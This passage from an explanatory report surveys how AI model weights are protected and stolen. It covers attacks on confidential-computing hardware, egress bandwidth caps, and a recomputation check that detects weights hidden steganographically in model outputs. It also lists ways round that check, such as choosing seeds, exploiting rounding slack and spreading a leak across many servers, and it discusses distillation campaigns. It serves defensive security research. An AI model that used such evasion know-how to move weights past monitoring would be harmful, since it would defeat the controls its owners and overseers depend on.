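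Despite the low overhead, Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without this protection. They attribute this to delays of 10 to 20 per cent, but that figure comes from studies of older chips, so delays should be becoming less of a deterrent. Meta uses trusted execution environments in Private Processing, its system for AI features in WhatsApp. Phala Network offers software for running programs, including chatbots, inside such environments. Both mainly promise users that the operator can't read their messages. A model's owner could use the same hardware to hide weights from a cloud company, but there is little public evidence that leading developers rely on it for this.

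### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers repeatedly broke the main systems in 2025 and 2026. In most of these attacks, the attacker controls the software that runs the server. The systems are supposed to withstand such an attacker, since a dishonest cloud company would have the same control.

Some attacks also need access to the hardware. In TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, the attacker places a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and those repetitions reveal enough to work out a secret key without breaking the cipher.

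The researchers recovered the key an Intel processor uses for attestation, which let them sign reports certifying any computer as a protected machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so AI software running without protection passed the checks. For an owner of model weights, this is worse than a leak of some memory, because the owner's key service would send the decryption key straight to the thief.

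DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, is cheaper and easier to hide. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the parts for their interposer at $159, excluding labour and development, and say that someone can install it in minutes. The interposer blocks chosen updates to memory, so the processor reads old data, which still decrypts properly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's TDX, this let them read a protected machine's memory and forge an attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they demonstrated the memory reads only in TDX's default mode. The forgery also worked in a stricter optional mode.

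Other attacks need no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two attacks on AMD's current system that researchers published in November 2026. Mior requires an attached device, such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server. It disrupts the start-up process so that part of the memory protection is never set up. The attacker can then read and change a protected machine's memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts, or make a malicious machine pass as a harmless one.

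Skyfall reads data that the processor leaves behind in its cache, a small, fast internal memory. An attacker needs to control only the hypervisor to use it. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, the same kind of key that protects an encrypted checkpoint. They had altered the machine to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could use a known technique instead.

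Attestation can also fail even if every key stays secret. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that a client can check a genuine protected machine and still send its encrypted data to a different, compromised one. The attestation shows what software is running but not where. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. A key service that sent decryption keys over such a connection would presumably face the same risk.

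### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD treated the physical attacks differently from the software ones. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies published advisories on TEE.fail, but said their products were not meant to resist attackers with physical access. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel has told them an update can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a fix requires new hardware. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption with every write. Intel gave that up to expand the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which large models need.

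AMD issued repairs for the November attacks. It lists new firmware for Mior and new microcode (the processor's internal instructions) for Skyfall, both dated 12 August, three months before the attacks became public. But customers get the updates through their server makers, which AMD planned to supply with the Skyfall fix in November and the Mior fix in December. An owner can require the latest version before releasing a key, though this works only if the attestation can be trusted. More repairs will be needed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws that same week, including critical ones in the software for TDX.

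These were all laboratory demonstrations, and none involved stealing a large model. *TEE Anchor* also notes that a guarded data centre makes an interposer much harder to install. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways around the guards: a dishonest technician, parts tampered with before delivery, and a government order for the company to grant access.

Chuang and colleagues recommend approving individual processors known to be in secure buildings and refusing keys to all others. A company that owns its servers could do this fairly easily, because it knows which chips it bought and where it put them. This would block a forged report from a thief's own computer, unless the thief had taken the attestation key from an approved machine.

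### Scrambling the memory

CloakLM leaves the weights unencrypted, which reduces overhead. Inference software normally puts each block of weights into one long stretch of memory in a predictable order, so someone who obtains a raw copy of an AI chip's memory can rebuild the model from it. CloakLM breaks the weights into two-megabyte pages, scatters them in memory, and can rearrange them again while the model runs. The software keeps a map of their locations. It also loads the layers in random order and fills spare capacity on the link to the chip with dummy traffic, to slow down anyone using that link to extract the memory.

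In a test, an attacker with a copy of the memory took about eight hours to rebuild an 11-gigabyte part of a Llama model. With CloakLM on, the attacker could not rebuild 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic raised the time to extract 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Answers took no longer than before, provided the software didn't rearrange the pages too often.

The attacker in this test tried one order of the pages after another. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so trying them all is hopeless. But a thief might be able to work out the order from the pages' contents. Each page still contains two megabytes of real weights, and neighbouring pages from one block might have recognisable statistical similarities. The thief could also keep the scrambled copy until someone invents a better method of sorting it.

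Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they acknowledge that CloakLM offers no defence if the attacker controls the server's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, can read the map, or can alter the code that does the calculations. It therefore can't replace a trusted execution environment, which is meant for a server whose operator may be the thief. It might be a useful addition, since it makes a raw copy of the chip's memory harder to use.

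### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them or having the key, and the answer is also encrypted. A toy version with very small numbers shows how this can work.

Suppose the owner wants a cloud company to multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 2. The owner's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the owner adds a small random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

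3 + 1×10 + 4×1,001 = 4,017

2 + 2×10 + 7×1,001 = 7,029

The cloud company multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 28,235,493. The owner divides this by 1,001, keeps the remainder, 286, and reads its last digit, 6. This works because the division removes the multiples of the key, leaving 13 × 22 = 286, and the multiples of 10 don't affect the last digit. Anyone could guess a key this small, so real systems use far longer numbers and more complicated mathematics.

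The small multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with every multiplication. If the company multiplied the result by another encrypted 3 with the same noise, the remainder should be 286 × 13 = 3,718. That is larger than the key, so the owner would get 715 and read the last digit as 5 instead of 8. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the noise without revealing the numbers, but his method takes a lot of computing. A language model also uses operations other than addition and multiplication, which the software has to approximate.

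Encrypted inference is still far too slow to be practical for large models. In 2024 a system called THOR took about ten minutes on one AI chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights. K3 uses nearly a thousand times as many weights for each token. THOR also encrypts only the user's text and leaves the weights readable on the server, while an owner worried about copying needs the weights encrypted. Encrypting both would make the multiplications slower. Newer systems may be many times faster than THOR, but they would need to be many thousands of times faster to compete with ordinary inference.

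If homomorphic encryption were fast enough, it would separate von Neumann's two uses, copying and running. A thief could copy the encrypted weights and even run the model on them, but the answers would come out encrypted. The owner would have to decrypt every answer for customers, so a dishonest cloud company could send back some encrypted weights instead of an answer. The owner would therefore need proof that the company had done the right calculation, or would have to release so little from each decryption that stealing the model this way would take too long.

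### Dividing the weights among servers

In multi-party computation, several servers calculate together and none of them holds the whole secret. To share the weight 3 among three servers, the owner splits it into random pieces whose sum ends in 3, such as 5, 1 and 7. The user splits the input 2 in the same way, into pieces such as 9, 6 and 7. Each server gets two of the three pieces of each number, multiplies some of them, and adds up the products.

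| Server | Weight pieces | Input pieces | Calculation | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 1 | 9 and 6 | 5×9 + 5×6 + 1×9 = 84 | 4 |
| B | 1 and 7 | 6 and 7 | 1×6 + 1×7 + 7×6 = 55 | 5 |
| C | 7 and 5 | 7 and 9 | 7×7 + 7×9 + 5×7 = 147 | 7 |

The last digits add up to 16, which ends in 6, the right answer. Between them, the servers have multiplied every weight piece by every input piece exactly once. Server A has the pieces 5 and 1, but the third piece could be any digit, so those two reveal nothing about the weight. Any two servers together have all three pieces and can rebuild the weight.

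A thief who copies everything on one server gets only random numbers. This is much better than splitting a checkpoint into quarters, which puts a quarter of the real weights on each machine. But either kind of split helps little if the machines share an administrator, so the three servers should preferably have different owners.

The method is slow because the servers have to exchange data after each layer of multiplications. The 2023 paper on PUMA, a three-server system of this kind, reports about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. vLLM ran K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, so PUMA took about 35,000 times as long per token, even though LLaMA-7B is about a fifteenth as demanding as K3. Later systems have been considerably faster, and multi-party computation seems closer to practical use than homomorphic encryption. An owner might already accept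 its slowness for a small, valuable model that answers a few important questions a day.

### Programs that hide their contents

The quantum token schemes depend on obfuscation to hide the weights inside a program that people can still run. In the strongest form of obfuscation, having the program would reveal nothing more than sending it inputs and reading the outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program.

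Their proof constructs a program that defeats any obfuscator. In outline, the program contains two long random passwords, a and b, and a secret. If someone enters a, it outputs b. If someone enters another program, it runs that program on a and outputs the secret if the result is b. Otherwise it outputs zero.

Someone who can only send inputs will never learn the secret, because that would require guessing a password or finding a program that outputs b when given a. Someone who has the obfuscated code already has such a program, the code itself, and can get the secret by running it on a copy of itself. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled code must still do everything the original did. The trick resembles von Neumann's in using one string both as a working machine and as data.

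Barak and colleagues ruled out an obfuscation method that works for every program, but many useful programs might still be possible to obfuscate. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether any particular language model can be obfuscated. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that always produce the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers later found ways to achieve this under certain assumptions, but it does not guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

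Without a one-time memory or a quantum token, even perfect obfuscation would not stop a thief from copying the model and running it. Obfuscation would protect the owner's methods and make the model harder to modify, but most thieves would be content to use it as it is.

### What the owner has to trust

Each of these methods leaves the owner depending on something other than the secrecy of the file.

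| Method | What a thief can do with the copied data | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Nothing without the key | The people who hold the key, and every machine that decrypts the weights |
| Trusted execution environment | Nothing, unless an attack exposes the key or the memory | The chip makers, the software inside the protected area, and the building's guards |
| CloakLM | Try to put the pieces in order | The server's operating system and firmware, and the lack of a better sorting method |
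| Homomorphic encryption | Run the model but not read its answers | The mathematics, and whoever decrypts the answers |
| Multi-party computation | Nothing with the data from one server | The servers' operators not to combine their pieces |
| Obfuscation alone | Run the model freely | Not applicable, since it doesn't prevent unauthorised use |

*AMD SEV-SNP* lists what AMD's customers have to take on trust: that nobody built a back door into the processor during manufacture, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that its security firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its certificates are authentic. An AI company can't check most of this for itself. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of NVIDIA's system from patents and experiments because NVIDIA has published little about it.

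For a model the size of K3, only the trusted execution environment is fast enough to use today. Its overhead is a few per cent, and it is probably worth having in any data centre because a thief must then do more than take over the hypervisor or copy a disk. It gives the best protection in a guarded building run by a company the weights' owner trusts. The owner most needs to keep the operator out when the model runs on a customer's own premises, but there the operator has all the time and physical access needed to use an interposer.

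## Limits on how fast weights can leave a data centre

Encryption and protected hardware tend to fail all at once, since an attacker who gets the key or can read the memory has access to the whole model. A daily cap on the amount of data leaving the company's data centre still works after they fail. Weights are very large and customers' answers are small, so a cap with enough room for the answers could make copying the weights very slow. Even an attacker with complete control of a server might need months to get the model out.

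At least one leading company limits its traffic for this reason. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security measures for the launch of its model Claude Opus 4, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's systems can also block traffic that looks unusual. The company hoped to lower the limits until even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The announcement gives no figures. In the accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that the first version of its new safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect". Other companies may have similar limits that they have not announced.

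### How long a theft would take

A simple formula gives the time an attacker needs:

days = S / (c × R × f)

S is the size of the weights file, R is the amount of data that leaves the data centre each day, and f is the share of that traffic that could carry stolen data undetected. The thief can compress the file by a factor of c before sending it.

Suppose the file is one terabyte and the service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day.

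| Thief's method | c | f | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the traffic | 1 | 1 | 1 day |
| Use all the traffic, with a file ten times smaller | 10 | 1 | 2.4 hours |
| Stay hidden | 1 | 0.005 | 200 days |
| Stay hidden, with a file ten times smaller | 10 | 0.005 | 20 days |

A thief who used all the outgoing capacity would leave none for customers, so the company would notice almost immediately. It would then have between a few hours and a day to cut the connection. To stay hidden, a thief would have to copy the weights much more slowly.

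The first and third rows match an example in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its answer of about one day is right only if the unit is gigabytes.

They distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to find and stop it. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing. Two hundred days is a long time by this standard, since Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October. But an old model could still help someone carry out a cyberattack, even if no customer would pay for it.

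### Checking answers by recomputing them

The difference between one day and 200 depends on f, and therefore on how well the company can detect steganography, the hiding of data inside ordinary-looking text. A simple filter can look for long strings of numbers, or for wording to which a language model assigns low probability, but a careful attacker can write text that passes both tests. Rinberg and colleagues propose a stricter check, based on how a model's software chooses each token.

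To pick a token, the software turns the model's scores into probabilities and uses a random number. A program generates such numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first word if the number is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.35, the software should pick the first word. Anyone who repeats the calculation with that seed will get the same word, so if the server sent the second one, something is wrong.

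However, honest servers don't always get exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. The boundary at 0.6 might come out as 0.6001. This doesn't matter if the random number is 0.35, but if it is 0.60005, an honest server could pick either word. The checker has to accept both, which leaves an attacker some room to hide data.

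In the proposed system, the company logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers. The server can run a finished answer through the model in a single pass, so checking a short text is roughly three to five times as efficient as writing it. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

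To work out how much could still get through, Rinberg and colleagues define a game:

1. The attacker and an outside accomplice agree on a method.
2. The attacker's server gets a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and writes an answer.
3. A checker, called the warden, either flags the answer or lets it through.
4. The accomplice reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the string.

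The attacker wins only if the warden lets the answer through and the accomplice gets every bit right. In the main version of the game, the accomplice knows the seed too.

The proof works by counting the answers the warden would accept. If there are only K of them, the attacker's chance of winning is at most K/2ⁿ, whatever method the attacker uses. With K = 1,024, for example, an answer can reliably convey no more than 10 bits. In the experiments, rounding made more than one token acceptable at about 2 per cent of positions. A 500-token answer would then have about 10 such positions and, with two acceptable tokens at each, could convey about 10 bits.

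The researchers tested the check on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers counted the tokens that the warden would have accepted at each position, which gives an upper limit on how much any attacker could smuggle out. They did not test any actual smuggling attempts.

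For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a server could leak less than 0.5 per cent of what it could convey if it chose its tokens freely. A freely chosen token conveys about 16 bits, so the limit is below 0.08 bits per token, or five bytes in a 500-token answer. At about a kilobyte per answer, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day sends a billion answers. It could therefore leak at most five gigabytes a day, and a terabyte would take at least 200 days.

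The paper gives two different rates for false alarms. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent. The rate applies to each token, so an ordinary 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at 1 per cent, while only about one answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01 per cent.

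Neither figure counts every token that fails the seed test, because only those the warden labels "dangerous" count as false alarms. It labels a failing token "suspicious" instead if the token is among the eight that the model rated most likely. The researchers kept suspicious tokens below 0.5 per cent of all tokens.

### What the check relies on

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server but not the verification server. Both run the same model, so whoever broke into one might be able to break into the other. The researchers suggest running the verification server on separate equipment, inside a trusted execution environment, or with almost no connection to the network. The verification server only has to report whether an answer passed, so it can send very little data.

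The log must also be complete and safe from alteration, and every answer that leaves must match a logged request. Attackers must not know in advance which answers the company will check, or they could hide data in the others. The server must have no other way to send signals, such as varying the delay before each answer.

The paper's main threat model lets outside attackers choose the seeds, but an appendix contradicts this by requiring seeds from a trusted source that no attacker can influence. A company should follow the appendix, because an attacker who can choose among seeds can use the choice to send a message, and every answer will still pass the check.

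*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) applies a related method to agreements about how each side may use its computers. All traffic passes through a separate device that records it in encrypted form, and neither side has to trust the other's hardware. An AI company could perhaps use a similar device to prevent a compromised server from accessing its log.

The 0.5 per cent limit may not hold for a large commercial service. K3 has more than 90 times as many weights as the largest model in the tests, and busy servers may produce less consistent results. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5 per cent of points, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model on their own equipment. More branching leaves more room for hidden data. They also didn't test servers that use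 a small helper model to guess several tokens ahead, a technique vLLM's developers used to speed up K3. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely guess, which could raise the limit.

The researchers present the check as a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 on RAND's scale, and as only one defence among several. They thank a colleague for insights from implementing it in real-world settings but don't name a company that uses it.

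### How far a thief can shrink the weights

A company that compresses a model wants it to run quickly and well straight away, whereas a thief needs the file to be small only while copying it out of the data centre and can spend time and money repairing the model afterwards. Brown and colleagues studied how much easier this makes the theft. They compressed two open models, trained them a little further to restore their quality, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

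| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The abstract says that attackers could shrink a model 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The results for the smaller model roughly support the figure of 16. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, had already given that figure. The larger model lost 22 points despite milder compression, but it had only a twentieth as much training afterwards, so more training might have recovered some of the loss.

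The evidence for reductions of 100 times or more comes from Llama-3-70B. Its weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues didn't run full tests on the compressed model, so they haven't shown that it would still work well.

These reductions also start from 16 bits per weight, while K3's checkpoint already uses four. Compressing K3 to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink it from 1.4 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, a factor of only three and a half. With 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic and f at 0.005, the theft would take about 80 days instead of 280. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained for four-bit weights would still work well after being compressed this far.

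Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. They assumed that the attacker controls 200,000 customer accounts, can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive, and compresses the model to 1/32 of its size. The table shows the times that follow from their estimates.

| What each account receives per day | Full-size model | Compressed model |
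|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

How fast weights can leave depends heavily on compression and on the kind of answer the service provides. The hidden share of a tenth is 20 times the limit Rinberg and colleagues found, so their check would considerably slow the theft of a text model. But they tested it only on text, and nearly all the traffic in the lower rows is images, speech and video. Compressing the model 32-fold would also damage it, since that leaves half a bit per weight, less than in any row of the MMLU table.

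The estimate includes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. For the text-only service, this gives the thief about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting the full-size model out unnoticed, compared with 83 per cent for the compressed one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active attacker might be easier to catch, but their calculation doesn't account for this.

One of the three defences tested was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress. The difficulty rose by only 3 to 10 per cent, which would at best lengthen a 20-day theft to 22 days.

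Another defence was to change the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with standard mathematics. The researchers got one layer working again after a few dozen training steps, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

The researchers were most hopeful about a fingerprint that records when and where a copy was in use, though no fingerprint would slow the theft itself. It has 128 bits and takes a tenth of a second to add to a layer. It was still fully readable after a short period of further training. The researchers did not test it against deliberate removal, and report no test of whether it survives the heavy compression they expect a thief to use.

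### Sending shorter answers

The owner can also compress the model's answers, which lets it lower the cap without turning customers away. The program gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can do better because it can predict most of the words, and this method has reduced text such as Wikipedia to about a tenth. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by asking the model to rewrite them as briefly as possible and then compressing the result.

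If a model is one terabyte and the company sends out 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, reducing that traffic to a tenth would let the company set the cap at 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who used all the permitted traffic would then need ten days instead of one to copy the weights. If the traffic were reduced to 3 per cent, copying them would take about a month.

This helps less against a thief who stays hidden. If the compression preserves every word, it also preserves the five hidden bytes in each answer. R is ten times smaller but f is ten times larger, so the theft still takes 200 days. Rewriting, by contrast, reduces the number of tokens that leave, so they can carry less hidden data.

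The paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside replies to each with one bit. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the protected computers can run an identical copy of the small model to work out what it will ask. The researchers tried this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that only the stronger models had solved on the easier tests, and 7 to 38 per cent of those on the harder tests.

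Most of that improvement probably came from giving Haiku more time to think. When it answered its own questions, it corrected 19 per cent of its mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 23 per cent when Opus helped. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it did slightly better without Opus. Customers who pay for the large model would notice the difference, so this method isn't ready to replace ordinary answers.

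### Ways round the limit

A cap on each server does little if the attacker controls many servers. Ten thousand compromised servers could each send a different ten-thousandth of the model at the same time. Suppose each server normally sends 0.1 gigabytes a day, but the company allows one gigabyte to cope with busy periods. Together the servers could send ten terabytes a day, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in 2.4 hours. The company therefore also needs a limit on combined traffic, set only slightly above the normal total. If it has several data centres, it needs to watch for leaks spread across all of them.

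Legitimate traffic may grow faster than models. If a service became ten times as busy while its model stayed the same size, the hidden theft would take 20 days instead of 200, or two days with tenfold compression. Speech and video would add far more traffic than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on different machines from the software that produces images and speech, so that the servers with the most valuable weights only need to send out text.

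The cap also protects small models poorly. A model with 30 billion weights at four bits each takes up 15 gigabytes, which a hidden thief could send in three days at five gigabytes a day. A company that has fine-tuned an open model may have even less protection, because its changes can sometimes be stored in a small separate file. At that rate, a thief could send a 100-megabyte file in about half an hour.

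A thief may not need to send the weights out through the model's answers, because developers have their own network connections. A developer with valid credentials could upload a checkpoint to outside storage. The company can restrict those connections too, and probably more tightly, because they don't have to carry customers' traffic. But network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

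A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights only needs to get its 32-byte key out of the data centre, and the key could be hidden in seven ordinary answers from the model. No practical cap on traffic could prevent this, so the company has to keep the key away from the inference servers.

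## Copying a model from its answers

Someone who can't get at the weights, the key or the server can still open an account and ask the model questions. Von Neumann considered a comparable way to copy machines, in which a machine tool is given an object instead of a description, examines it, lists its parts and builds another one from the list. He set the idea aside, partly because a working machine may react when probed.

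A language model is easier to examine in that questions leave its weights unchanged, so a customer can ask millions of them. But the customer sees only the text that the weights produce together, while von Neumann's tool inspects the parts themselves. How far questions can replace inspection depends on whether the customer wants the actual weights, a model that behaves almost identically, or just some of the same abilities.

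### Recovering actual weights

In March 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that customers could recover the last layer of some commercial models. This layer turns the network's internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some companies let customers see part of its output.

A tiny model shows how the method works. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the internal list has two numbers. The last layer multiplies the first number by (1, 0, 2, 1) and the second by (0, 1, 1, 3), then adds the results. The internal numbers (1, 1) produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 4), while (2, 1) produce (2, 1, 5, 5) and (1, 2) produce (1, 2, 4, 7). A customer who sees only the scores can notice that

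3 × (1, 1, 3, 4) − (2, 1, 5, 5) = (1, 2, 4, 7).

Any other set of scores will also be a mixture of the first two, so the internal list must contain two numbers. The customer now also knows the layer, except for an unknown mixing of the two internal numbers that doesn't affect the scores.

Real interfaces showed only the few highest-scoring tokens, but customers could see the others by raising their scores. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, whose internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the researchers deleted the weights afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One remedy is to stop customers from raising tokens' scores and viewing the top scores in the same request.

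The last layer holds a very small share of a large model's weights. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and an internal list of 7,168 numbers, it would have about 1.1 billion weights, or 0.04 per cent of K3's total.

Later in 2024, Carlini, Adi Shamir and others recovered nearly a million weights, in all layers, from a small image classifier that returned only a label for each picture. They looked for places where a slight change to the picture makes the network respond differently. This requires very fine adjustments to the input, which a chatbot's customers can't make because they send whole tokens.

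The amount of information in the answers also limits copying. A token conveys at most about 16 bits, and K3's four-bit checkpoint contains about 11 trillion bits. If the weights can't be compressed much without loss, recovering them exactly from text would take about 700 billion tokens even at 16 bits per token, and ordinary text conveys much less than that.

### Reproducing the behaviour

A model with different weights could still give almost the same answers as the original. Whoever builds the imitation cannot ask the original every possible question, because a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 4.3 billion prompts of two tokens and 281 trillion of three. They have to collect a sample of answers and hope the new model handles other questions the same way.

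For a narrow job, such as sorting customers' complaints into 20 categories, a few thousand examples may be enough for the two models to almost always agree. Closely matching a leading model on everything it can do is much harder, but a competitor hardly needs to do that, since it may want only the model's skill at programming.

### How distillation works

The usual method for acquiring abilities is distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A standard measure of the student's error is

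−(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.1 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.29.

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number. The lowest it can go is about 0.90, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked. The student then trains to make that word more likely, and over many answers the teacher's picks reflect its probabilities. This takes more examples than training on the probabilities directly, but it needs no special access.

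The teacher can also write out the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer, which shows the student how to solve similar problems. Or it can score the student's own attempts, and the student then trains to get higher scores. In that case, the student may never train on an answer that the teacher wrote.

### The campaigns against American companies

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

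Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. The request data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

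Anthropic later gave larger figures. In a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the spring. In another report, published in September, Anthropic gave a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. About three-quarters of the exchanges came from one campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

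| Company accused | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, images |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Not broken down in the Reuters report |
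| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the last two rows probably count some of the same exchanges.

The American government's most detailed account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models. They also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

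Parts of the advisory are hard to follow. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August or September 2025, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Their list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI has published that model's weights, so anyone can collect its answers without an OpenAI account. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

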